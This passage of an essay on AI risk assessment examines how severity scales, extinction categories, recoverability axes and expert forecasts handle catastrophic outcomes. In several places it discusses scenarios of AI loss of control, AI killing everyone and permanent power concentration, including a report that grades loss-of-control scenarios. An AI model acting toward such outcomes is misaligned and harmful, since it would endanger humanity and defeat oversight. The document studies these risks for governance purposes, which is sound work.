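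On this scale the loss of control (C) is orange, because 0.01 percent a year comes to about 1 percent a century. The attack (B) is far too small to appear, so a developer would need another scale to compare the two. The colours also depend partly on expert agreement, since Turchin and Denkenberger would let scientists agree to call AI red even if nobody could estimate its probability. That may be reasonable for their purpose of communicating with the public, but an outsider could not check the rating.

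### Earthquakes and hurricanes

Seismologists had the same problem and solved it by changing what they measured. Charles Richter's 1935 magnitude scale and a later one based on surface waves both relied on the size of an earthquake's waves at certain frequencies. In the largest earthquakes, those waves stop growing in step with the energy released, so the readings level off. The 1906 San Francisco and 1960 Chilean earthquakes both measured a little over 8 on the surface-wave scale.

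In the late 1970s, Hiroo Kanamori and Thomas Hanks developed the moment magnitude scale, which depends on the area of the fault that slipped, the distance it moved and the stiffness of the rock. This scale does not level off. The San Francisco earthquake is now rated 7.9 and the Chilean one 9.5, which means the Chilean earthquake released about 250 times as much energy. Kanamori and Hanks also made the new scale agree closely with the old ones for moderate earthquakes, so most familiar readings hardly changed.

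An organisation could treat severity in the same way, replacing the bands with a continuous number such as the base-10 logarithm of the death toll. The attack would then have a severity of 4, the war that kills 500 million people 8.7, and extinction 9.9. Adding the logarithm of the probability gives 1.7 for the attack and 5.9 for the loss of control, and the risk with more expected deaths always has the higher total. This is the International Maritime Organization's method of adding two indices, with continuous numbers in place of bands. It removes the errors caused by the grid but still depends on the estimates of probability and deaths.

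The Saffir-Simpson hurricane scale still has only five categories, and Category 5 covers all wind speeds from 157 miles an hour upwards. In 2024, Michael Wehner and James Kossin described a hypothetical Category 6 starting at 192 miles an hour and found that five storms had already passed that speed, all since 2013. The director of the US National Hurricane Center replied that Category 5 already stands for catastrophic damage, so the need for another category was unclear. Robert Simpson, one of the scale's inventors, had argued that winds above the Category 5 threshold would seriously damage any building, however well designed.

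A single top category makes sense for hurricanes. Turchin and Denkenberger observe that the hurricane scale turns obscure wind readings into expected damage to houses, which helps people decide whether to evacuate. A family that would leave for a Category 5 storm would also leave for a Category 6, and the damage to a house cannot grow once the house is gone. The toll of an AI catastrophe, however, can grow until nobody is left, and a developer has more options than a family deciding whether to evacuate.

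### Empty bands, false precision and ordinary disasters

One objection to a longer scale is that its upper bands would be empty, so assessors would have no past cases to compare a new risk with. No AI incident has come near 3.5 million deaths, and even modest levels of harm can lack cases. MIT reports that only one incident in its tracker is rated above "negligible" for direct environmental damage.

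Empty bands are a defect in a record of past incidents but not in a method for assessing future ones, which has to cover events that have not happened. The examples in the Harm Severity Levels also come from outside AI, and they work fairly well up to level 5, where assessors can compare a scenario with the Second World War. At level 6 the examples are a third world war and an Ebola pandemic with a long incubation period, neither of which has occurred. An organisation whose activities could not kill millions of people can leave out the upper rows.

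A more serious objection is that extra bands invent precision, because nobody can validate an estimate that an AI system would kill 500 million people rather than 50 million. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* concedes that estimates for unprecedented events are subjective and that other assessors may not be able to reproduce them. It therefore uses coarse bands and requires assessors to record their evidence and assumptions. Raman and colleagues call the method "highly useful" but warn that using it alone could focus attention only on dangers that people can assign meaningful probabilities to. They do not yet recommend any single framework as a standalone assessment.

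The risk table shows how accurately assessors must place the largest outcomes to rank them correctly, though not whether they can do so reliably. If an assessor put the loss of control one severity level too low, at level 5, its risk level would be 6, still above the attack's 5. If the assessor also put the attack one level too high, the two would tie. Putting the loss of control two levels too low would produce a tie or a reversal. In this example, the longer scale still ranks the risks correctly when only one of them is misplaced by one level, which can mean an error of a factor of a hundred in deaths. A single top band also relies on an estimate, because it ranks the two risks as if their death tolls were the same.

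Stretching the scale can also make ordinary disasters look minor. One death is enough for the top band in MIL-STD-882E, but on the stretched scale it falls in the lowest of six levels, called "marginal but non-trivial". A plane crash that kills 200 people, with a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening each year, has a risk level of 3 out of 9. Managers who are used to treating the bottom third of a scale as green might accept a risk that they would previously have reduced.

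This is a good reason not to transfer the old colours to the new scale by position. The requirement to act should depend on the size of the risk, and adding rows for larger disasters does not change the size of the plane crash. The managers can keep their old requirements for the lower levels, much as moderate earthquakes kept their magnitudes.

The thresholds that developers and lawmakers use also fit inside the longer scale. New York's and California's thresholds of 50 deaths fall in severity level 2, and OpenAI's threshold of "thousands" begins in level 3. A developer could require its basic safeguards from level 2 up and use the higher levels to decide how much more to spend. It would reject the $1 billion safeguard for an event at level 2 or 3 and buy it for one at level 5 or 6. It would need a closer estimate only at level 4, which runs from 40,000 to 3.5 million deaths.

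## Treating extinction and irreversible harm as a separate category

The top Harm Severity Level still includes both a war that kills 500 million people and the death of everyone. Another band could separate them, but only by death toll. Some philosophers think the main difference is that humanity could recover from the war, and a death toll doesn't measure that. They therefore think extinction and other irreversible outcomes need their own category, not just another band.

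### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference is between peace and the 99 percent war. He disagreed, and The New York Review of Books quotes him as saying that the difference between the two wars is "very much greater", because killing the last 1 percent would also destroy humanity's entire future.

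Counting deaths gives the opposite answer. If 8.2 billion people are alive, the 99 percent war kills 8.118 billion, and extinction kills only 82 million more. On the logarithmic scale described earlier, both outcomes have a severity of 9.9.

Parfit's order therefore depends on future people. Let F be the number who would live if humanity survived, and w the weight of losing one such life compared with one death today. Let r be the chance that the survivors of the 99 percent war rebuild, and suppose that peace would secure the whole future. Then

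peace compared with the war = 8.118 billion + (1 − r) × w × F,

the war compared with extinction = 82 million + r × w × F.

The second difference is greater if

(2r − 1) × w × F > 8.036 billion.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes an estimate by Bostrom, which he calls conservative, of at least 10^16 future lives. Parfit held that the step from a war that kills 99 percent of people to one that kills everyone is a greater loss than the step from peace to the 99 percent war. If the survivors were certain to rebuild, Bostrom's figure would support this ranking even if a future life counted for only a millionth of a present one. But if they have less than an even chance of rebuilding, the ranking fails no matter how many future lives there are or how much each counts, because the 99 percent war would also destroy most of the future's expected value.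 The argument therefore supports sorting outcomes by the chance of recovery, and not simply by whether anyone survives.

### Bostrom's grid

Bostrom's 2002 article *Existential Risks* classified risks by scope (the size of the group at risk), intensity (how badly each member would suffer) and probability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces a later version, which has five levels of scope and three levels of severity (imperceptible, endurable and crushing). "Crushing" means death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. The examples below are illustrations and do not come from Bostrom.

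| Scope | Who suffers | Example of crushing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | One person | A fatal accident |
| Local | A region or a distinct group | The attack (B) that kills 10,000 people |
| Global | All or much of humanity | The 99 percent war, if the survivors soon recover |
| Trans-generational | Many generations | A collapse of civilisation that lasts for centuries |
| Pan-generational | All or almost all future generations | Extinction; permanent oppressive rule |

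Because a ruined life counts as crushing, permanent oppression can share a cell with extinction even if it kills nobody.

Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, objects that the version of the grid in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* mixes space and time on one axis. "Personal", "local" and "global" describe how many people a harm affects at once, but "transgenerational" also describes how long it lasts. The grid therefore has no place for a survivable genetic mutation that one family passes down indefinitely. Ageing is also hard to place, since it kills everyone without ending the human species.

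Torres would rate spatial scope and temporal scope separately, and keep "terminal" for outcomes that nobody survives. Extinction and permanent totalitarian rule would then differ only in whether anyone survives. Torres still thinks both can count as existential risks, because humanity could not recover or learn from them. For a company's risk register, the useful part of this proposal is that every risk gets a rating for how long the harm lasts, including risks that affect few people.

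### What counts as an existential catastrophe

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) argues against defining existential catastrophe as human extinction. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so at most premature extinction can count. The definition also leaves out outcomes that may be about as bad, such as the unrecoverable collapse and inescapable dystopia described earlier, or climate change that permanently lowers the number of people Earth can support.

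She prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, meaning the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability and added up. If V is this expected value, the event qualifies when

V before − V after > α × (V before − V if humanity died out painlessly now).

Greaves says that α, the "large fraction", could reasonably be 90 or 50 percent.

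Whether a global dictatorship qualifies can depend on α, the share of expected value that must be lost. Suppose that a free future is worth 100, extinction 0 and life under the dictatorship 20, and that the regime has a 1 percent chance of giving way to a free future. The expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 100 = 20.8, a loss of 79.2 percent. The dictatorship qualifies if α is 50 percent but not if it is 90 percent.

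Greaves uses a similar case against another definition, which requires a catastrophe to destroy humanity's "potential", meaning the best future still possible. Because the regime might fall, the best possible future is still worth 100, so the takeover would not count as a catastrophe. That is hard to accept when the chance of escape is only 1 percent.

Greaves's definition does not require permanence, because a short burst of suffering on an astronomical scale could reduce expected value as much as extinction does. She suggests that people who want to focus on realistic cases could add permanence as a condition. A developer that wants to track both severity and permanence therefore needs to rate them separately.

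### Recoverability as a second axis

The simplest way to separate extinction and irreversible harm from other outcomes is to rate every risk twice, once for how bad the harm is and once for how far humanity could recover from it. Human-rights standards already include remedy, and OpenAI's criteria mention irremediable harm, but neither has a scale for the recovery of humanity as a whole. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists reversibility as a dimension of AI harm, alongside severity and scope.

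The most developed attempt is *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. It grades loss of control over AI by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt.

| Degree | Meaning | Position among the scenarios they studied |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, easy to contain | None; below about $1.4 billion of damage |
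| Bounded loss of control | Great harm, difficult but possible to contain | 8 of 12 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as extinction | 4 of 12, all of them extinction |

The researchers reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They used the same estimate for both severity and persistence because, they explain, the literature rarely covers how long a harm would last, and longer disruptions tend to cost more. But plotting one number on two axes puts every scenario on the diagonal. The second axis therefore adds no information and cannot separate a costly disaster that ends quickly from a less costly one that never ends.

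Persistence also differs from recoverability. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting a harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, without standing the fallen ones back up. An attack that kills 10,000 people in an hour and then stops would have low persistence, although the deaths are irreversible. A regime that citizens could overthrow only after decades of struggle would have high persistence, although society might recover fully afterwards.

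Other researchers have since taken up the scheme. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), on using public information to detect loss of control, adopts a graded definition that varies in severity and over time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises the three degrees as low on both axes, high on severity alone, and high on both. None of these degrees covers a harm that is mild at any one time but impossible to stop, such as a slow loss of human influence over institutions.

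Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat recovery as a separate step in the path to disaster. They argue that anyone who predicts extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment must explain why rescue, adaptation and rebuilding would all fail. In numbers, the chance of an irreversible outcome through a catastrophe is

P(catastrophe) × P(no recovery, given the catastrophe).

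Two catastrophes may each have a 1 percent chance of happening. If humanity has a 1 in 10 chance of never recovering from one and a 1 in 1,000 chance of never recovering from the other, the chances of an irreversible outcome are 0.1 percent and 0.001 percent. Disempowerment needs a separate estimate because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, it could happen gradually, without any disaster.

### A separate register and a rule against offsets

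A developer could go further and keep a second risk register for irreversible outcomes alone, with its own budget and senior manager. The developer would rank these outcomes only against each other, so extinction could never rank below a lawsuit.

The practical argument for a separate category is that irreversible harm calls for different safeguards. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) splits the harm an AI agent could do into reversible and irreversible parts. It considers three safeguards: reviewing the agent's actions, undoing the damage, and removing the agent's ability to do harm. For irreversible harm, the first two cannot substitute for the third. If a company reports one total for all its safeguards, a good recovery plan could hide a lack of prevention.

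Such a register must be limited to harms from which humanity as a whole could not recover. Every death is irreversible, so if irreversibility were the only condition, the register would include many ordinary accidents.

The strictest form is a rule that no gain elsewhere may offset an increase in the risk of irreversible harm. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, mention a version called the lexical precautionary principle. Under a lexical rule, a developer would choose the option with the lowest chance of an irreversible outcome and compare other harms only to break a tie. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) supports the idea on fairness grounds, arguing that irreversible harm "cannot be offset".

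In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) proposes a related rule, maxipok, to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. He describes it as strongly action-guiding, which is weaker than an absolute ban on trade-offs.

The three forms give different results for a global authoritarian regime that takes permanent power without mass killing.

| Method | Rating of the regime | What the rating depends on |
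|---|---|---|
| Scale of deaths | Lowest, or none | Deaths alone |
| Second axis | Worst for recoverability; low for severity if only deaths count | Whether severity includes lost freedom and welfare |
| Separate register | Listed beside extinction | Whether assessors expect the regime to be permanent |
| Rule against offsets | Lowering its probability comes before any gain outside the category | Whether the category includes it |

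Stix and colleagues could not rate the regime because they left human disempowerment out of their study as too uncertain. If they had included it, a prosperous dictatorship might have rated low on both axes, since it would do little economic damage. The top level in the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues could include the regime as civilisation-scale harm to democratic norms, but would not distinguish it from a $100 billion loss.

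Protecting against extinction but not permanent dictatorship could make dictatorship more likely. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, discuss Bostrom's argument that preventing existential catastrophe may require extreme surveillance, which an authoritarian state could take over. Suppose such surveillance lowers the chance of extinction by 0.5 percentage points and raises the chance of permanent dictatorship by 0.6 points. A rule that protects only against extinction would require the surveillance, but a rule that covers both outcomes and treats them as equally bad would forbid it.

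### What lay people think

Schubert and colleagues tested whether the public shares Parfit's judgement. They asked people to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone. They used 80 percent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the three in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent or the one between 80 and 100 percent. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the second.

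In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five groups. One group received only the basic question. A second read about zebras instead of people, a third read about sterilisation instead of death, and a fourth was reminded to consider the long-term consequences. The fifth read that survivors would eventually enjoy a very long future, better than today in every way. The researchers repeated all five conditions with 855 Americans and two of them with 196 Oxford students.

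| Condition | UK | US | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23.5% | 18.8% | 36.9% |
| Zebras | 44.3% | 34.6% | Not tested |
| Sterilisation | 46.6% | 28.8% | Not tested |
| Reminder of the long term | 50.3% | 39.5% | Not tested |
| Very good future | 76.7% | 66.9% | 76.8% |

*Share who found extinction uniquely bad, among participants who gave the expected ranking.*

The differences from the basic question were statistically significant in every case except sterilisation in the US. Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the long term unless prompted. Among people who had made existential risk their main cause, 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad without a prompt.

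The basic result is fairly solid, since it held in three samples, but all the replications come from the same team. The prompted results are harder to interpret, because a reminder may help people think more carefully or may show them which answer the researchers have in mind. The promise of a very good future also removes the uncertainty that real assessors face. At most, the experiments show that many people accept Parfit's order if they also accept his picture of the future.

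Coleman and colleagues did not repeat the comparison, but their later surveys are relevant to whether extinction should have absolute priority. When they asked 185 Americans about extinction by itself, 62.7 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When another 251 ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 percent, and their median answer for how high it would have to be to become the top priority was 30 percent. In China the medians were 15 and 40 percent.

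The researchers also tried to change these priorities. In one experiment, they first asked people how likely the death of a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Asking this first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 percent, but neither it nor training in expected value changed how people ranked extinction against other issues. A developer therefore cannot claim public support for a rule that puts extinction before everything else, although public opinion does not settle whether the rule is right.

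### With and without future generations

Cremer and Kemp object that giving so much weight to lost future value depends on one contested ethical view. They call this view the "techno-utopian approach", which combines the beliefs that more happy lives make the world better, that humans should develop into something more advanced, and that the far future matters most. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes the first belief. They also note that under Bostrom's early definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe.

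Defenders can reply that Greaves's definition leaves "value" open, so people with different ethics can use it. She says it is controversial whether premature extinction would be enormously bad, and that people who doubt this may still think a totalitarian takeover meets the definition. Cremer and Kemp argue that an abstract definition hides the assessor's values but doesn't remove them. The example above supports them, because someone had to decide that life under the dictatorship was worth 20. They would study the probability of extinction separately from its ethics, and start the ethical study of other outcomes with dystopias that most moral theories reject. A developer could do the same by recording extinction as a factual outcome and giving its reasons for including each dystopia on the list.

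If only people alive today count, much of the case for a separate category disappears. Extinction is then about 1 percent worse than Parfit's war that kills 99 percent of people, and both can fit in one high severity band. Permanent dictatorship would still be very serious. If it reduced the value of the rest of life by a tenth for each of 8.2 billion people, the loss would equal 820 million deaths, enough for the highest Harm Severity Level. But a regime that lasted a century would be almost as bad as one that lasted forever, because almost nobody alive at its start would see it end.

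One practical reason to treat extinction separately doesn't depend on future generations. Grey and Segerie point out that humanity cannot learn from an existential catastrophe, so safeguards have to work before the first one. This justifies separate procedures for managing the risk, but it doesn't make extinction much worse than a war that kills almost everyone.

Some reasons for concern about extinction do not depend on adding up future happiness. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of births. The Americans surveyed by Coleman and colleagues gave the loss of human progress and a duty to protect future generations as two of their strongest reasons. Someone who accepts either of these has grounds to treat extinction as special without accepting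 Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 lives.

### Tiny probabilities

The rule against offsets has a serious problem with very small probabilities. Suppose a developer can either stop an attack that would certainly kill a million people or lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 10^15. The rule requires the second choice, although it would prevent only 0.0000082 expected deaths among people alive today. Almost any decision might change the chance of extinction by some tiny amount, so options would rarely tie on extinction risk and the developer would rarely consider other harms.

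Replacing the rule with ordinary expected value helps only if the expected number of future lives is not too large. With 10^16 future lives at full weight, the reduction in extinction risk is worth 10 lives, and stopping the attack is clearly better. But Cremer and Kemp also cite an estimate of 10^58 happy simulated minds. At that figure, the same reduction is worth 10^43 lives, and extinction again dominates every decision.

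If a developer ignored every risk below some floor, such as 1 in a million, it could approve a thousand decisions that each added a risk of 1 in 2 million and together added about 1 in 2,000. A limit on the total irreversible risk from all the developer's activities would prevent this. The developer could also set aside a fixed share of its safety budget for irreversible outcomes, so that it would not divert money from everything else to a speculative danger. The limit and the share would both be somewhat arbitrary, but anyone could see and dispute them.

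### Neglecting disasters that kill millions

A category for extinction can also make other disasters look unimportant. Cremer and Kemp think that, on Bostrom's view, work on disasters that do not threaten humanity's long-term future would plausibly count as what he calls "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes researchers on existential risk for paying strikingly little attention to the large literature on the history and prevention of genocide.

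According to Cremer and Kemp, Ord takes the more moderate position that large catastrophes deserve some resources because they can raise existential risk indirectly. They reply that nobody understands society well enough to separate direct risks from indirect ones so neatly, and they call the line between catastrophic and existential risk "hazy and arbitrary". Ord's argument is also incomplete, because it justifies preventing millions of deaths only by the effect on existential risk.

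A developer can avoid both problems by entering a disaster in both registers. Suppose a pandemic has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would kill 500 million people. The developer would record those deaths in full in the main register. If such a pandemic had a 1 percent chance of leading to extinction, the minimum that Turchin and Denkenberger assume for any global catastrophe, the developer would record an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year in the second register. This equals the extinction risk from loss of control (C) in the earlier example.

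## Whether assessors can tell the highest outcomes apart

Unlike the first register, the second needs an estimate of the chance that a disaster that kills 500 million people ends in extinction. Longer severity scales depend on similar estimates. If assessors can tell a risk of a million deaths from a risk of a billion, even roughly, a single top category discards information they have. Otherwise, extra bands only make guesses look more precise, and the single category is the better choice.

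### A survey of 272 experts

The main evidence about AI is the survey by Saeri and colleagues, published in June 2026. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. Each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk.

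Because experts rated severity only in their own fields, the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The experts spread their 100 points over the five severity levels twice, once assuming that companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

Without new measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of reaching the top level by 2030. With pragmatic measures, five risks stayed above 10 percent and all 24 stayed above 5 percent. The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity.

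| Risk | Mean severity out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

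The intervals are too wide to rank the first four risks firmly by their chance of catastrophe, and they describe only the uncertainty of the average. Individual experts differed much more, and Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the probability of the extremes. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and power centralisation, than about those with precedents, such as cybercrime.

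The experts agreed more readily about who would be harmed and who should act. They rated the vulnerability and responsibility of seven groups on five-point scales. AI users and members of the public affected by AI had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, but responsibility ratings of 2 or 3. Governance bodies and developers of general-purpose AI had responsibility ratings of 4 or 5. Companies that supply computing power and data were rated among the least vulnerable, usually at 2. The experts thought information, finance and national security were the most exposed of 14 economic sectors.

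Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90 percent of answers lay within one point of the median and most experts chose the median itself. Among ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81 percent met this test, compared with 14 percent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

Some of this agreement arises because the scale stops at 5. If one expert thinks the public is very exposed and another thinks it is ten times more exposed, both will answer 5. The top severity level can hide disagreement in the same way. Two experts may each give a risk a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, even if one is thinking of $100 billion of fraud and the other of human extinction.

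### Where the pilot study put the ceiling

The financial threshold for that top level was originally $10 billion. Six experts who tested the survey while thinking aloud found the figure too low, since estimates of yearly cybercrime damage already exceed it. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the upper limit of the level below, "severe", at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level. They considered adding a level but decided that it would require more effort from the experts without making the results much more precise.

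At least one expert noticed the gap and asked which category to choose for a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion. The same expert pointed out that a million software engineers each losing a year's work at $100,000 would count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole were flourishing.

The new threshold for the top level implies a value of $100,000 a life, which is better than the $10,000 the old one would have implied. The scale is still inconsistent between levels. "Severe" begins at 100 casualties or $100 million, which is $1 million a casualty. The top level begins at 1 million deaths or $100 billion, so the implied value of a life falls to a tenth as the harm gets worse.

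It is also unclear whether the $100 billion refers to one event or to the whole five years. Several written comments use $20 billion a year as the catastrophic level, apparently by dividing the total by five. On that reading, cyberattacks and AI-assisted scams have already passed that level, and an expert could reasonably put nearly all of the 100 points in the top level. If one expert in 20 moved all 100 points there from the lower levels, the panel's average chance of catastrophe would rise by five percentage points, half of the 10 percent reference level.

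In the comments, some experts also distinguished between outcomes that the scale treats as equal. One, writing about the loss of a shared sense of reality, suggested that "we may need a higher category of impact than catastrophic". Another imagined an AI system that creates a virus in a laboratory and kills everyone. A third expected many narrow AI systems to cause smaller economic and social damage, but thought a single superintelligence would be either safe or catastrophic. All three had views about outcomes above the threshold, but the survey's scale had no way to record them. The comments don't show that these views are accurate or that other experts would agree with them.

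Authoritarian lock-in is the clearest example of the differences in severity that the scale's ceiling hides. If it is in fact closer in severity to 100 million deaths, a 5 percent chance of it is as serious as five certain disasters that each kill a million people, but it adds only 5 percentage points to the top level.

### A tournament with a separate question for extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered larger disasters than the Delphi survey could distinguish. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and included experts on the main threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. It had 169 forecasters, according to Karger (2023) in *Forecasting existential risks*.

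The organisers asked for separate probabilities of catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction, defined as a world population below 5,000. The table gives the median answers for the period to 2100. For single causes, the expert medians come from specialists in that cause.

| Cause | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, experts | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters |
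|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 20% | 6% | 9% | 1% |
| AI | 12% | 3% | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 0.55% | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 1% | 0.8% | 0.01% |

Asking about extinction separately changed the ranking of risks. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill at least a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone. If they had been given a single top category starting at a tenth of humanity, they would have ranked nuclear war first. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that participants may have rated AI highest for extinction because it could deliberately hunt down survivors.

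Dividing each group's estimated chance of extinction by its estimated chance of catastrophe shows roughly how likely the group thought a catastrophe was to cause extinction. The result is approximate because a ratio of two medians is not the median of the individual ratios. For AI, it is 25 percent among experts and 18 percent among superforecasters, so the groups agreed fairly closely on how severe an AI catastrophe would be, although their estimates of its probability differed almost sixfold. For nuclear war, the figures are 7 and 2 percent. For engineered pathogens, they are 33 percent and about 1 percent, so the groups disagreed more about severity than about the chance of a catastrophe.

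These figures are some evidence that people can give different and fairly stable answers for outcomes far above the usual thresholds. The tournament counted only deaths, so the figures are not evidence about irreversible harm without extinction.

### Why the two sets of figures differ

Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasts from such tournaments, which put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 percent. Their panel gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance, which is 61 to 2,150 times as high.

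They attribute the difference to their lower threshold for a catastrophe, which was one million deaths rather than the tournament's 800 million. If the threshold explained the whole difference, between 1 in 61 and 1 in 2,150 of the panel's catastrophes would kill a tenth of humanity. Most events given a single rating would then be near the bottom of the category, but a few would be hundreds of times worse.

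But the two figures differ in several other ways. The Delphi scale also counts financial loss, damage to democracy and loss of privacy, while the tournament counted only deaths. The panel figure is a mean, which a few very high answers can raise, while tournament results are usually medians. The panel's experts rated only their own fields, where Saeri and colleagues think they may be especially worried, and some had nominated themselves. The tournament also took place three years earlier, before the release of ChatGPT. These differences make it impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the death toll.

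Saeri and colleagues also write that their panel's judgements agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. They cite a question on the website Metaculus about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a loss of $200 billion. The panel's thresholds were 1 million deaths and $100 billion, so rough agreement between the two estimates is weak support for either.

### What happened after the tournament

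Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's mind, even though the forecasters had four months to do so and incentives to share their best arguments. This suggests that discussion alone would not bring assessors to the same severity band.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated the attempt with 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was about 0.1 percent. The researchers also asked about the next 1,000 years and a broader set of outcomes that included extinction, major declines in population and very low reported well-being. The concerned group's median was then 40 percent, and the sceptics'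 was 30 percent.

The groups nearly agreed on a broad category after differing two-hundredfold on a narrow one, and a defender of the single category could cite this result. However, the time horizon and the set of outcomes changed together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. Developers also can't use agreement on a broad category to decide which of its outcomes to prepare for.

The tournament's short-term results give no reason to prefer the 3 percent estimate of extinction from AI to the 0.38 percent one. The Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public, though both underestimated progress in AI. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that short-term accuracy was not correlated with beliefs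 about existential risk.

The same analysis found that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. This is a reason for a company to ask many assessors and take the median. The framework behind the Harm Severity Levels instead takes the highest estimate when assessors can't agree.

Astral Codex Ten, whose author put the chance of extinction from AI alone at 33 percent, raises the possibility that the tournament's incentives were at fault. Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers rewarded long-term forecasts partly by how well participants predicted other people's answers. The blog also compares the tournament's figures with Toby Ord's estimate of 16 percent, which it describes as a chance of extinction, but Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, which is broader. Part of the gap therefore comes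 from comparing different outcomes, a mistake that separate categories would help to prevent.

### How people read bands and large numbers

Even accurate bands don't help managers who misread them. Sutherland and colleagues tested for misreading in two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people in Britain, using a matrix modelled on the UK's National Risk Register. Participants saw one or two flood risks, labelled only A and B, and answered questions such as which risk had fallen the most.

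In the first experiment, participants who saw a standard matrix answered 7.6 of 18 comparison questions correctly, and those who read a short text answered 7.2. The difference was not statistically significant. Participants who saw a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the worst corner answered 7.75 correctly, slightly more than those who read the text.

The labels on the axes mattered much more. In the second experiment, the researchers told all participants that each level was five times greater than the one before. Some participants saw levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and scored 7.6 on average. Others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, and averaged 10.4. Most of the gain remained when the researchers excluded questions whose answers participants could read directly off the 1-to-625 labels. Participants were slightly worse at reading a risk's level from these labels, perhaps because the labels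 were unfamiliar.

This is good evidence that the numbering of a scale affects how well lay readers understand it, and it suggests that a longer scale should show its multiples. But multiplying labels do not help with an open-ended top band. A label of 625 marks "catastrophic" as five times as bad as the band below, but a pandemic in that band could kill 750 times as many people as the band's lower limit. The participants also read only ratings that the researchers had assigned. No study of this kind has shown that assessors can assign ratings to the highest outcomes.

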